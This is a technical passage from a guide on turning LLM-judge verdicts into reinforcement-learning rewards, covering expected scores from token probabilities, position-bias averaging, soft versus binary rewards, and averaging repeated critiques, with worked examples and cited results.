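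$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad\qquad s = \sum_{k \in K} k\,p_k$$

Here $K$ is the set of allowed ratings, $z_k$ is the logit of rating $k$, $p_k$ is its renormalized probability, and $s$ is the expected score. If an interface returns probabilities instead of logits, dividing each rating's full-vocabulary probability by the sum for all allowed ratings gives the same $p_k$.

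Suppose a judge reads the two explanations of the blue sky, and the second comes closer to a 9.

| | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Answer 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8 | 8.35 |

If the program always takes the most likely rating, the answers tie. If it samples each verdict from these probabilities, they tie 48.5% of the time, Answer 2 leads 41.5% of the time, and Answer 1 leads 10% of the time. The expected score puts Answer 2 ahead by 0.35 every time, because it is calculated directly from the probabilities, without sampling a rating. Any critique written before the verdict is still sampled, however, and a different critique would change the probabilities.

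If "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0, the expected score of a yes/no verdict is the probability of "Yes". In a rubric, each criterion contributes its weight times its probability of "Yes". If the three criteria with weights 3, 3 and 1 have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, the answer earns 5.75 instead of the 6 that the written verdicts would give.

Different judgements can produce the same expected score. A judge that puts all its probability on 5 and a judge that splits it equally between 1 and 9 both give an essay 5.00. The split may occur when the essay's value depends on a factual claim that the judge cannot check. A developer who wants to discourage the model being trained from taking such risks would have to subtract a penalty for the spread of the score distribution.

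### Pairs, in both orders

For a pair of answers, the listed tokens are "A" and "B", and the renormalized probability of a letter is the score of the answer in that position. To counter position bias, the program runs the comparison twice, with the answers swapped. If $p_1$ is the probability that the judge picks Answer 2 when it comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when it comes second, the score is

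$$\bar p = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2)$$

A judge might give Answer 2 a 0.90 probability of being better when it is shown first and 0.30 when it is shown second. The two written verdicts contradict each other, and a common rule records them as a tie. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.60, a weak preference for Answer 2.

In a simple model of the bias, an unbiased judge would prefer Answer 2 with log-odds $m$, showing Answer 2 first adds $b$ to the log-odds, and showing it second subtracts $b$. The average $\bar p$ is then above 0.5 exactly when $m$ is positive, so averaging preserves the order of preference however strong the bias is, but it does not recover the size of the preference. With $m = 1$ and $b = 3$, the two readings are 0.98 and 0.12 and their average is 0.55, while the unbiased judge would have given 0.73. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities recovers $m$ exactly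 under this model. In the example with 0.90 and 0.30, it gives 0.66 instead of 0.60.

Real judges may not follow such a simple model. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several judges, warns that judges' comparison probabilities may be biased and inconsistent.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends order averaging to judges that may also declare a tie. It adds up the probabilities of each outcome over the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest sum. Suppose the judge's probabilities that Answer 2 wins, ties or loses are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 in the other. The most likely outcome is a win in the first order and a loss in the second, so the common rule would record a tie. The sums are 1.05, 0.45 and 0.50, so *TrustJudge* records a win for Answer 2.

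Order averaging doubles the number of judgements, and the result is still a score for a pair, not a reward for each rollout.

### Origins

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels about harmful answers with a judge model's verdict probabilities. The judge read a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). The renormalized probabilities of the two letters became the training targets for a separate preference model, which supplied the reward. When the judge gave its verdict directly, these soft targets worked much better than targets of 0 and 1.

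When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

The narrow range drastically reduces the margins of confident verdicts. A probability of 0.97 corresponds to a margin of 3.5 in log-odds, but clamping it to 0.60 reduces the margin to 0.4. The preference model's target is then the same small margin for every confident comparison, which preserves the verdict's direction but discards its strength. Clamping helped, which suggests that the strength carried little usable information.

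The expected score became widely known through *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), a method for grading generated text such as summaries. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge first writes its own evaluation steps. The program then weights each score from 1 to 5 by its probability and divides the total by the maximum score. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because one digit often dominated the written scores and whole numbers produced many ties.

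On a benchmark of summaries, Liu and colleagues found that the version with probabilities had a lower Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, than the version with plain scores. They attributed this to ties in the plain scores, which the measure counted neither as agreements nor as errors. A judge could therefore raise its tau by giving the same score to both items in a difficult pair. In reinforcement learning, such a tie provides no signal about which of the two responses is better.

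*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) brought the expected score into reinforcement learning with a method called direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). In ordinary RLAIF, a judge labels pairs of answers, and the labels train a reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates every rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the expected score, rescaled to between −1 and 1. In 60% of comparisons on a summarization task, people preferred the summaries of a policy trained this way to those of a policy trained through a reward model. The two methods differed in more than score granularity, since the reward model was trained on a fixed set of answers, while the judge could grade whatever the policy was currently writing.

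### Reading the right tokens

A program that reads only the judge's first token can return a plausible but wrong score. On a scale from 0 to 10, many tokenizers split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". Suppose a judge would write "10" with a probability of 0.6 and "9" with a probability of 0.4. The correct expected score is 9.6, but the program finds 0.6 on "1" and 0.4 on "9" and returns 4.2. The best answers in the group then receive some of the lowest rewards. To fix this, the program can run the judge for one more step and multiply the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it. Alternatively, the developer can choose a scale whose scores are all single digits, such as 0 to 9 or 1 to 5.

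A score on a scale up to 100 can be read in one step only if the tokenizer has a single token for every number on the scale. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, had GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 100 and weighted the number tokens by their probabilities. In its example, a judge that gives "30" a probability of 0.6 and "40" a probability of 0.4 produces a score of 34. Because the weighted average can fall between round numbers, the reward can take many more values than the judge tends to write.

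The judge may also put some probability on tokens that aren't ratings, such as a space, an asterisk or the word "The", which causes subtler errors. Wang, Song and colleagues criticise G-Eval because its score probabilities need not add up to 1, although the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does renormalize them. Without renormalization, the probability on other tokens can easily affect scores more than a difference in quality does. If two answers both have an expected score of 8.00 after renormalization, but the ratings account for 98% of the probability for one and 90% for the other, the unnormalized scores are 7.84 and 7.20. That gap of 0.64 is nearly twice the gap between the two explanations of the sky, and it reflects only how likely the judge was to answer in the expected format.

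Renormalization can hide cases where the judge was unlikely to give a rating. If the ratings hold only 2% of the probability because the judge was about to write a sentence, dividing by 0.02 still produces a normal-looking score. The program should therefore log the total before dividing and flag judgements where it is low. It should also count variants of the same rating, such as "8" with and without a leading space.

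Another mistake is to apply the softmax to probabilities instead of logits. *TrustJudge* describes the correct conversion to logits in its text, but its formula exponentiates the probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 100, a judge that is certain of a 90 would then score 51.2, and one certain of a 50 would score 50.5. GRPO would undo most of this compression, but under Dr. GRPO the differences between the judge's rewards would almost disappear.

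Some commercial interfaces return only the most probable tokens, and others return no probabilities. When Liu and colleagues built G-Eval on GPT-4, they could not read its probabilities, so they sampled 20 outputs and used the frequency of each score instead. For Answer 2 in the table, the average of 20 sampled ratings would have a standard error of 0.13, while the probabilities from a single judgement would give 8.35 exactly.

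### Evidence that the expected score ranks better

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the expected score (the mean) with the most likely rating (the mode). Its tests covered judges that scored one answer at a time, scored two answers together, or ranked a pair. The mean gave higher accuracy in 42 of 48 cases. The gains were especially large when judges scored one answer at a time on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

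This is good evidence of a consistent direction, but the cases are not fully independent because they combine the same judges, datasets and formats. A count of wins also doesn't measure the size of the gain. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, which are most common when a judge scores answers separately on a coarse scale.

Wang, Song and colleagues support the same choice with a proof that two different rating distributions can have the same discrete score but different expected scores. In the example of the two explanations of the sky, 8 is the most likely rating for both, but the means differ. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that the difference in means reflects a difference in quality. The mean also loses information. Probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for ratings 7, 8 and 9 describe a confident judge and an unsure one, but both have a mean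 of 8.00.

The experiments used many language models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark that covers eight kinds of task, and to 500 harder questions from ArenaHard. For 10,800 pairs of answers, they tested whether a judge's separate scores agreed with its direct comparison of the two. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with the comparison in 23.32% of pairs. The new method, which has the judge use a finer scale, such as 100 points, and takes the expected score, reduced this to 14.89%.

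Some of this reduction is automatic, because a pair counts as a conflict when its two scores tie but the direct comparison picks a winner. If a judge has such ties in 20% of pairs, breaking them at random would resolve half of them and lower the conflict rate by ten percentage points without improving the judge's accuracy. However, the new method also produced fewer conflicts than the G-Eval-style baseline, whose scores are continuous too, so tie-breaking is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The finer scale, the renormalization or both may explain the rest.

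They also tested whether pairwise verdicts were consistent with each other. In sets of four or five answers, they looked for circular preferences and for cases where A ties with B and B with C but A and C do not tie. Adding up the probabilities from both orders lowered the share of sets with such a violation from 15.22% to 4.40%. Most of the violations had involved ties. Some of these are not really errors, since A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, and the judge may notice only the larger gap between A and C. The share of pairs with exactly the right verdict also rose, by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points across judges of different sizes.

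None of these experiments trained a policy. They show that token probabilities contain information about the ranking of answers, which is necessary for a useful reward. Calibration is a separate question, which includes whether 8.35 and 8.00 are the right distance apart.

### What a critique does to the probabilities

The probabilities are most informative before the judge has written anything that settles the score. Once it has written "this is a solid explanation and deserves an 8", the next digit is almost certain to be 8. The expected score is then 7.99 or 8.01, which adds little information beyond the digit itself.

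The uncertainty does not vanish. It moves from the verdict to the critique. Let $c$ be a critique and $k$ the rating that follows it. The variance of the rating has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(k \mid c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[k \mid c]\big)$$

The expected score removes the randomness of the verdict after a given critique, but not the variation from one critique to another. Suppose that 60% of a judge's critiques support an 8 and 40% support a 9, and that each critique states its score. The average rating is 8.4, but the expected score after any single critique is close to 8 or 9. The variance within a critique is almost zero and the variance between critiques is 0.24, so nearly all the noise remains. Averaging over several critiques would recover the 8.4, but the judge would have to generate them all. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time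 Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* also uses repeated samples, and it takes the full pattern of votes into account because a narrow split means something different from near-unanimity.

In the judgment-distribution study, judging without a critique was more accurate in 14 of 16 cases when judges scored answers and the program took the mean. The study suggests that critiques harm pointwise scoring by smaller models through sharpening, in which the judge commits to one line of reasoning and loses its initial uncertainty. Bai and colleagues saw the same loss of uncertainty in *Constitutional AI*, as did Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *RRC*.

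Reasoning can still help a judge. A critique can find an error that the judge would otherwise miss, and the judge's certainty afterward is then justified. *Rethinking LLM Judges* tested this on two collections of competition mathematics with human grades. Free-form reasoning often made the grades less consistent without significantly changing performance. Structured reasoning restored the agreement with human grades and often improved on direct scoring, especially for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of critique. It also depends on the task, because it is easier to establish by reasoning that a step in a proof is wrong than that one good essay is slightly better than another.

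Whether to have the judge write a critique depends on which errors do more harm. If the judge mostly fails to notice mistakes, a critique is worth the compute, but the developer needs another way to spread out the scores. If the judge can already tell the answers apart but its written scores cluster, reading the probabilities without a critique gives finer rewards for much less compute.

Using log-odds as the reward spreads out the collapsed probabilities. Values of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, a gap of 2.3. Raising the temperature, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, also widens the gap between the two probabilities. Neither operation separates differences due to the answers from differences due to the wording of the critique. Clamping instead removes differences among confident verdicts, on the assumption that they are mostly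 noise.

### Soft and binary rewards in training

The most direct test in reinforcement learning comes from Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Their judge compared the last step of a solution with a reference answer written by an expert and wrote one word, without a critique. The binary reward was the verdict itself, 1 or 0. The soft reward was the probability of the verdict token:

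$$r = \begin{cases} P(1) & \text{if the judge's verdict is 1} \\ 1 - P(0) & \text{if the judge's verdict is 0} \end{cases}$$

If the two tokens share all the probability, both lines give $P(1)$, and the reward doesn't depend on which verdict the judge sampled. If other tokens have some probability, the second line adds their probability to the reward, so a rejected answer gets slightly more than an accepted one with the same $P(1)$. Renormalizing over the two tokens would remove this difference.

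Su and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on either 30,000 school mathematics problems or 30,000 college questions from dozens of subjects. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the larger one's verdicts. They also varied the training algorithm, using RLOO, REINFORCE (the basic method of raising the probability of well-rewarded answers) and REINFORCE++, a refinement of REINFORCE. The table shows the percentage of test questions each trained policy answered correctly.

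| Algorithm and judge | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

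On mathematics, the soft reward made no clear difference. Scores fell by 0.2 points on average, and with 9,000 test questions, differences below about one point could easily be due to the choice of questions. Su and colleagues suggest that comparing a result with the reference is easy in mathematics, so the judge put nearly all the probability on one verdict. The soft reward is then close to 0 or 1, which makes it almost the same as a binary reward.

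On the mixed subjects, the soft reward gained 3.7 and 3.9 points with REINFORCE and about 2 points with RLOO, but lost 1.5 and 0.1 with REINFORCE++. Su and colleagues attribute the gains to more cautious scores in ambiguous cases, where a binary verdict would have given full credit or none. This explanation fits the contrast with mathematics but doesn't account for REINFORCE++, where the judge was equally unsure and the soft reward didn't help. The best soft result, 31.2%, is only 0.9 points above the best binary one, 30.3%, so changing the algorithm gained about as much as changing the reward. The table gives one result for each combination, and repeated runs could vary by more than the smaller differences.

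The test results also call for caution because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct graded the test answers, and the same model was either the judge during training or the teacher of that judge. A policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well on the test. However, the model's grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the other subjects.

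Su and colleagues also claim that soft rewards scale better to more data. Their scaling experiment, which includes the paper's longest successful runs, doesn't test this because it used only binary (yes/no) rewards. As the data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy on the mixed subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained judge and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with a fixed rule.

A continuous reward can be worse than a binary one. Su and colleagues also trained the policy with two rules instead of a judge. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, while the soft rule used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. With RLOO, the soft rule reduced accuracy from 58.5% to 44.6% on mathematics and from 26.3% to 16.6% on the mixed subjects. Jaccard similarity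 could take many more values, but a correct answer lost reward for every extra word. Token probabilities worked better because they depended on whether the answer was right.

The algorithm also matters when the judge is confident. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, and the judge gives seven of them a probability of 0.99 and one 0.97. Binary rewards would all be equal, but with soft rewards GRPO amplifies the small gap by dividing by the standard deviation, though the gap probably reflects only the phrasing of the lower-scoring rollout. Soft rewards are therefore safer without that division, at least on tasks where most groups are all correct or all wrong.

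### A trained head in place of the verdict token

The verdict token is a narrow outlet for what the judge has computed. Just before the verdict, the network holds an internal representation of the prompt, the answer and any critique, a vector with thousands of components called the hidden state. A developer can train a small output layer, or head, to read a score directly from it:

$$r = w \cdot h(x, y, c) + b$$

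Here $h$ is the hidden state after prompt $x$, answer $y$ and critique $c$, and training sets the weights $w$ and constant $b$. This is the output layer of a scalar reward model, applied after the judge has written its critique.

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built such a model in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. They first trained it on critiques from a larger model. It then generated its own critiques of the same answers, and they trained the head on those so that it would learn from the kind of text it would receive in use. They trained the head with the Bradley-Terry loss on human-style preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher than that of ordinary scalar models for a base model with 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points higher for one with 70 billion.

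With the head, the judge can write a critique and still produce a spread of scores, because the score isn't confined to ten tokens that compete for probability. The Bradley-Terry loss also lets the margin between two scores be read as the log-odds that one answer is preferred, which isn't true of the gap between two expected scores. However, Ankner and colleagues tested the scores in practice by using them to select the best of several answers, which depends only on the scores' order. It is therefore unclear whether the margins are good enough for reinforcement learning, where they set the size of each update.

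Adding a head makes the judge less flexible. The head needs preference data, and its weights fit one kind of judgement, so a new line in the instructions may change the critique without changing the score in the intended way. A head also doesn't remove the variation between critiques. If one critique includes praise for the remark about violet light and the next omits it, the hidden states differ, and the head returns two precise but different scores for the same answer.

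Training can also preserve the spread in the verdict token itself. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* trains a judge to match the distribution of human ratings instead of a single label. Its main loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the share of annotators who gave rating $k$ and $p_k$ the judge's probability. If five of ten annotators give an answer an 8, four a 9 and one a 7, the loss is lowest when the judge's probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the expected score is 8.3. A judge trained on the majority label alone would learn to put all its probability on 8. Ten annotators are a small sample, however, and another ten might split differently. The method therefore includes adversarial training, which also prepares the judge for distributions somewhat different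 from the observed one. This makes the spread a learned estimate of human disagreement, but it requires several ratings for each answer, which most preference datasets don't have.

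## Averaging repeated judgements and limiting noise

A critique usually determines the verdict before the judge states it, so the token probabilities after one critique are little help in predicting the verdict that would follow another critique of the same answer. A developer can measure this variation by sampling several critiques, then average their verdicts to get a score with more levels and less noise than a single verdict. Sampling more critiques takes more compute, and averaging does not remove errors that all the critiques share.

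### From one critique to many

Let $v$ be a verdict and $c$ a critique. Before the judge has written anything, its probability of reaching $v$ on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$P(v \mid x, y) = \sum_c P(c \mid x, y)\,P(v \mid x, y, c) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[P(v \mid x, y, c)\big]$$

The overall probability is therefore the probability after each critique, averaged over critiques. Suppose a judge must decide whether an explanation of the blue sky is complete. After 70% of its critiques it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and after the other 30% a probability of 0.01. The overall probability of "Yes" is 0.70, but a program that reads the probability after a single critique gets either 0.99 or 0.01. If it averages the probabilities from ten critiques, it usually gets a value between 0.5 and 0.9.

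Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, built this average into GenRM, a judge of mathematics solutions. They trained Gemma models to check a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it was correct. The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_i)$$

with $K = 32$ critiques in most of their tests. They call the method majority voting, although the formula takes a mean of probabilities.

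In one published example, a solution to an algebra problem contained a simplification error. The printed critique caught the error and ended in "No", but the average over critiques was 0.438, so many of the others must have missed it. With only one critique, the same solution could have received a reward near 0 or near 1, depending on which critique the program sampled.

On grade-school problems, averaging as few as two critiques beat a single critique written with the most likely token at every step. Zhang and colleagues mostly used the scores to pick the best of several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. This raised the share of solved problems from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, and from 28% to 44.6% on the harder MATH problems. Averaging explains only part of these gains, because picking from several solutions helps with any decent scorer. On college mathematics, the model solved 47.6% of problems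 unaided, 53.0% when a scalar model picked from 32 solutions, and 56.1% when GenRM did. GenRM could beat the scalar model even with one critique per solution. They left the use of GenRM in reinforcement learning to future work.

### How fast the noise shrinks

Count a "Yes" as 1 and a "No" as 0, and let $p$ be the overall probability of "Yes". A verdict $V$ has mean $p$. Since $V^2 = V$, its variance is $\mathbb{E}[V^2] - p^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent verdicts add up to $np(1-p)$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so

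$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar V) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the standard deviation is 0.46 with one verdict, 0.23 with four and 0.11 with sixteen. Halving the noise takes four times as many verdicts.

Averaging the token probabilities instead of the written verdicts reduces the variance further, but the size of the reduction depends on how strongly each critique determines the verdict. In the example with 0.99 and 0.01, each critique nearly determines it, so the variance falls by only 5%. If the probability of "Yes" were 0.6 after half of the critiques and 0.8 after the rest, the variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.01, and the probability from one critique would be as precise as the average of 21 written verdicts.

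For learning, the noise matters in relation to the real differences between the rollouts. Suppose that the true quality of the rollouts in a group has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q = 0.5$ points and that each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e = 1.0$. The correlation between the average of $n$ ratings and true quality is

$$\rho_n = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

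The last column of the table gives the probability that the better of two answers half a point apart gets the higher average, if the noise follows a normal distribution.

| Ratings per rollout | Noise in the average | Correlation with quality | Better answer ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 92% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 99.8% |

In a large group, GRPO gives a rollout whose quality is one standard deviation above the mean an average advantage of $\rho_n$, which is 0.45 with one rating, 0.89 with sixteen, and 1 with a perfect judge. Noise inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which shrinks the part of the advantage that reflects quality and leaves the rest random. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the part that reflects quality keeps its size. The random part is twice as large as that part with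 one rating and half as large with sixteen.

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured the noise of a real judge. They took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight responses to each. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct then rated every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They treated the 16 passes as 16 raters and measured how well the raters' rankings agreed with Kendall's coefficient of concordance. For $n$ raters, $m$ responses and no ties, it is

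$$W = \frac{12\,S}{n^2(m^3 - m)}$$

where $S$ adds up the squared differences between each response's total rank and the average total rank. Identical rankings give a $W$ of 1, and rankings without any agreement give a value near 0. The median over the prompts was 0.614, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between two passes. If this figure also describes the ratings themselves, one rating has a correlation of 0.77 with the judge's long-run average, and the mean of four has a correlation of 0.92. This judge was therefore less noisy than the one in the table, although the comparison is with its own average opinion and not with true quality.

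Patel and colleagues suggest that stable training needs a $W$ of at least 0.9, but they did not test this threshold. $W$ can be low even when the judge isn't very noisy, because eight responses from the same model may be almost equally good, and a little noise then reorders them. Their plots show that the average rating depended more on the prompt than on the response. Some responses did get very inconsistent ratings. The largest standard deviation was about 4.5, which on this scale requires roughly half 1s and half 10s. The judge's instructions may partly explain this. In the training runs, Patel and colleagues told the judge to give the lowest score whenever a response broke any requirement, including factual accuracy. If the noise test used the same instructions, a judge that was unsure about one fact would have switched between a high rating and a 1.

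### What extra ratings gained on benchmarks

Averaging also adds levels to the scale. The sum of $n$ whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 is a whole number from $n$ to $10n$, so the average can take $10n - n + 1 = 9n + 1$ values. Eight ratings allow 73 values and 32 ratings allow 289. In the earlier example with two explanations of the sky, averaging 16 ratings would score the better one higher in about 96% of comparisons and cut ties from nearly half to about 2%.

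Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* on DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a judge they trained to benefit from repeated sampling. The judge reads all the responses to a prompt, writes its own criteria, criticises the responses against them and rates each from 1 to 10. The program shuffles the responses for every new sample to counter position bias, and adds up each response's ratings at the end. This sum is $k$ times the average of the $k$ ratings, so using the sum instead of the average makes a difference only under Dr. GRPO.

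The table gives the average accuracy on four sets of benchmark scores, which test whether a judge finds the better response.

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, ratings added | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| The same, best half of the samples only | | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Pairwise judge, majority vote | 67.0 | 67.6 | |
| Pairwise judge, token probabilities | | 68.1 | |
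| Critique followed by a scalar head | 68.5 | 68.8 | |

The gain from one sample to eight is large partly because single samples were a weak baseline. When DeepSeek-GRM always chose the most likely token, it scored 69.9 with one critique. Eight samples scored only 0.7 points higher than that, and 32 scored 1.1 higher. Some of the gain may also come from fewer ties, because the test broke ties between ratings at random and sums of ratings tie less often.

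Choosing which critiques to count helped more than collecting more of them. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a critique had led to the right ranking, and added up only the ratings from the half of the critiques with the highest predictions. With 32 samples, this raised the score from 71.0 to 72.8. Using only the critique with the highest prediction scored 71.5, slightly more than using all 32. The critiques evidently differed in quality, and a plain average weights them all equally.

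The judge with a scalar head, which followed the design of Ankner and colleagues, gained almost nothing from averaging. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, its scores hardly varied even when its critiques differed a lot, so there was little noise to average out.

They also compared repeated sampling with using a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 samples from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5, and one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. The comparison is biased towards sampling because the larger version had less training as a judge and no reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy on the resulting rewards in any of these experiments.

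### Errors that every judgement shares

The formula $p(1-p)/n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows, but only because it measures the distance from the judge's own average. Suppose that each rating is

$$r_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ an error that occurs in every judgement of this answer, and $e_i$ new noise each time. The average of many ratings approaches $q + b$. GRPO cancels $b$ if it is the same for the whole group, but not if it differs between rollouts, for example because the judge overrates long answers.

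If the ratings in the example with $\sigma_q = 0.5$ and $\sigma_e = 1.0$ also share an error that is unrelated to quality and has a standard deviation of 0.5, one rating has a correlation of 0.41 with quality and the average of sixteen has a correlation of 0.67. The correlation cannot exceed 0.71, however many ratings are averaged. The reward's correlation with the shared error rises in exactly the same way, so a policy trained on averaged ratings learns to exploit that error as efficiently as it learns to improve quality.

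DeepSeek-GRM's results on questions with checkable answers show how large such errors can be. The judge picked the correct response 59.8% of the time with one critique and 60.4% with 32, where guessing would get 50%. When it could see the reference answer, it picked correctly 91.6% of the time. The judge mostly lacked the knowledge or skill to check the answer, and sampling more critiques didn't provide either.

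*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which training used lists of yes/no requirements that a model wrote for each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 100 on each requirement 25 times at a high temperature, and the scores were averaged. For comparison, the same judge also scored whole responses 25 times without a checklist. When the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave an average of 100 to both a perfect translation and a garbled string of words and symbols from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the perfect translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.0.

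The difference carried over to training. Each version of the judge labelled pairs of responses for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model's average score fell from 77.3 to 75.2 with the plain judge and rose to 78.6 with the checklist. Both versions used the same number of ratings, so the improvement came from asking about specific requirements and from small programs that checked some of them exactly.

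### Mean or majority vote

A developer with several verdicts can average them or keep only the most common one. For a yes/no question, the majority becomes more reliable with more verdicts. If 70% of a judge's critiques end in "Yes", the majority of 15 verdicts will be "Yes" 95% of the time. Majority voting is useful when the program needs a single decision, such as whether to keep an answer in a dataset.

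Using the majority vote of repeated judgements as the reward discards the margin of the vote. For three answers with overall "Yes" probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95, majority voting over enough judgements gives rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The first two rewards differ by a full point despite the answers' similar probabilities, and the last two are the same despite a much larger difference in probability. Averaging the judgements would instead give rewards close to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95.

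A majority vote over ratings, which takes the most common one, has the same weakness. The most likely rating for both explanations of the sky is 8, so the more ratings the program collects, the more likely the vote is to tie. The mean separates the two explanations more reliably as ratings are added. A majority vote also leaves the reward with its original ten levels, however many ratings the program collects.

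One extreme rating can move the mean a long way. Seven 8s and a 1 average 7.125, less than the 7.5 average of four 7s and four 8s. If the 1 came from a parsing error, it is better to use the median, which is 8 here, or to drop the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. However, the 1 may instead come from the only critique that noticed a serious mistake, and both methods would ignore it.

### What averaging costs

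The small training run from the beginning needed 256 rewards per step, so sixteen critiques per rollout would mean 4,096 critiques per step and 409,600 over the whole run. At 500 tokens per critique, the judge would generate about two million tokens per step. The samples can run in parallel, and Liu, Wang and colleagues expect that eight would add little delay, but running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation.

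In the checklist project, grading on a machine with eight H100 GPUs took 32 hours with three ratings per requirement, 40 hours with five, 72 with ten and 92 with 25. Grading time rose more slowly than the number of ratings, probably because the judge has to read the instruction and the response only once for all the samples. Training took about three hours on a similar machine, so grading with 25 ratings took about thirty times as long as training.

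Policies trained on labels from three, five or ten ratings did about as well on two benchmarks as the policy trained on labels from 25. Their gains were less consistent on FollowBench, which tests instructions with several constraints, especially for constraints on content and situation. GRPO may need more ratings than this suggests. The project used direct preference optimization, which trains on fixed pairs of responses, so the scores only decided which response was better and which pairs to keep. It also graded each response once, before training, whereas GRPO needs ratings for new rollouts at every step.

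The noise also averages out across rollouts and prompts, so a developer could spend the same compute on more rollouts with fewer ratings each. Let a rollout cost $C_r$ to generate and a judgement cost $C_j$. If the variance of the gradient is proportional to the variance of the rewards divided by the number of rollouts, the gradient is least noisy for a given budget when

$$n = \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_q}\sqrt{\frac{C_r}{C_j}}$$

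When the noise is twice as large as the spread in quality, this gives two ratings per rollout if a rating takes as much compute as a rollout, and four if it takes a quarter as much. Sixteen would be the best number only if a rating took 1/64 as much compute as a rollout. This guide is rough and fits Dr. GRPO better than GRPO, but it suggests that averaging many ratings suits judges that write short verdicts on long answers.

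### Splitting a rating into thresholds

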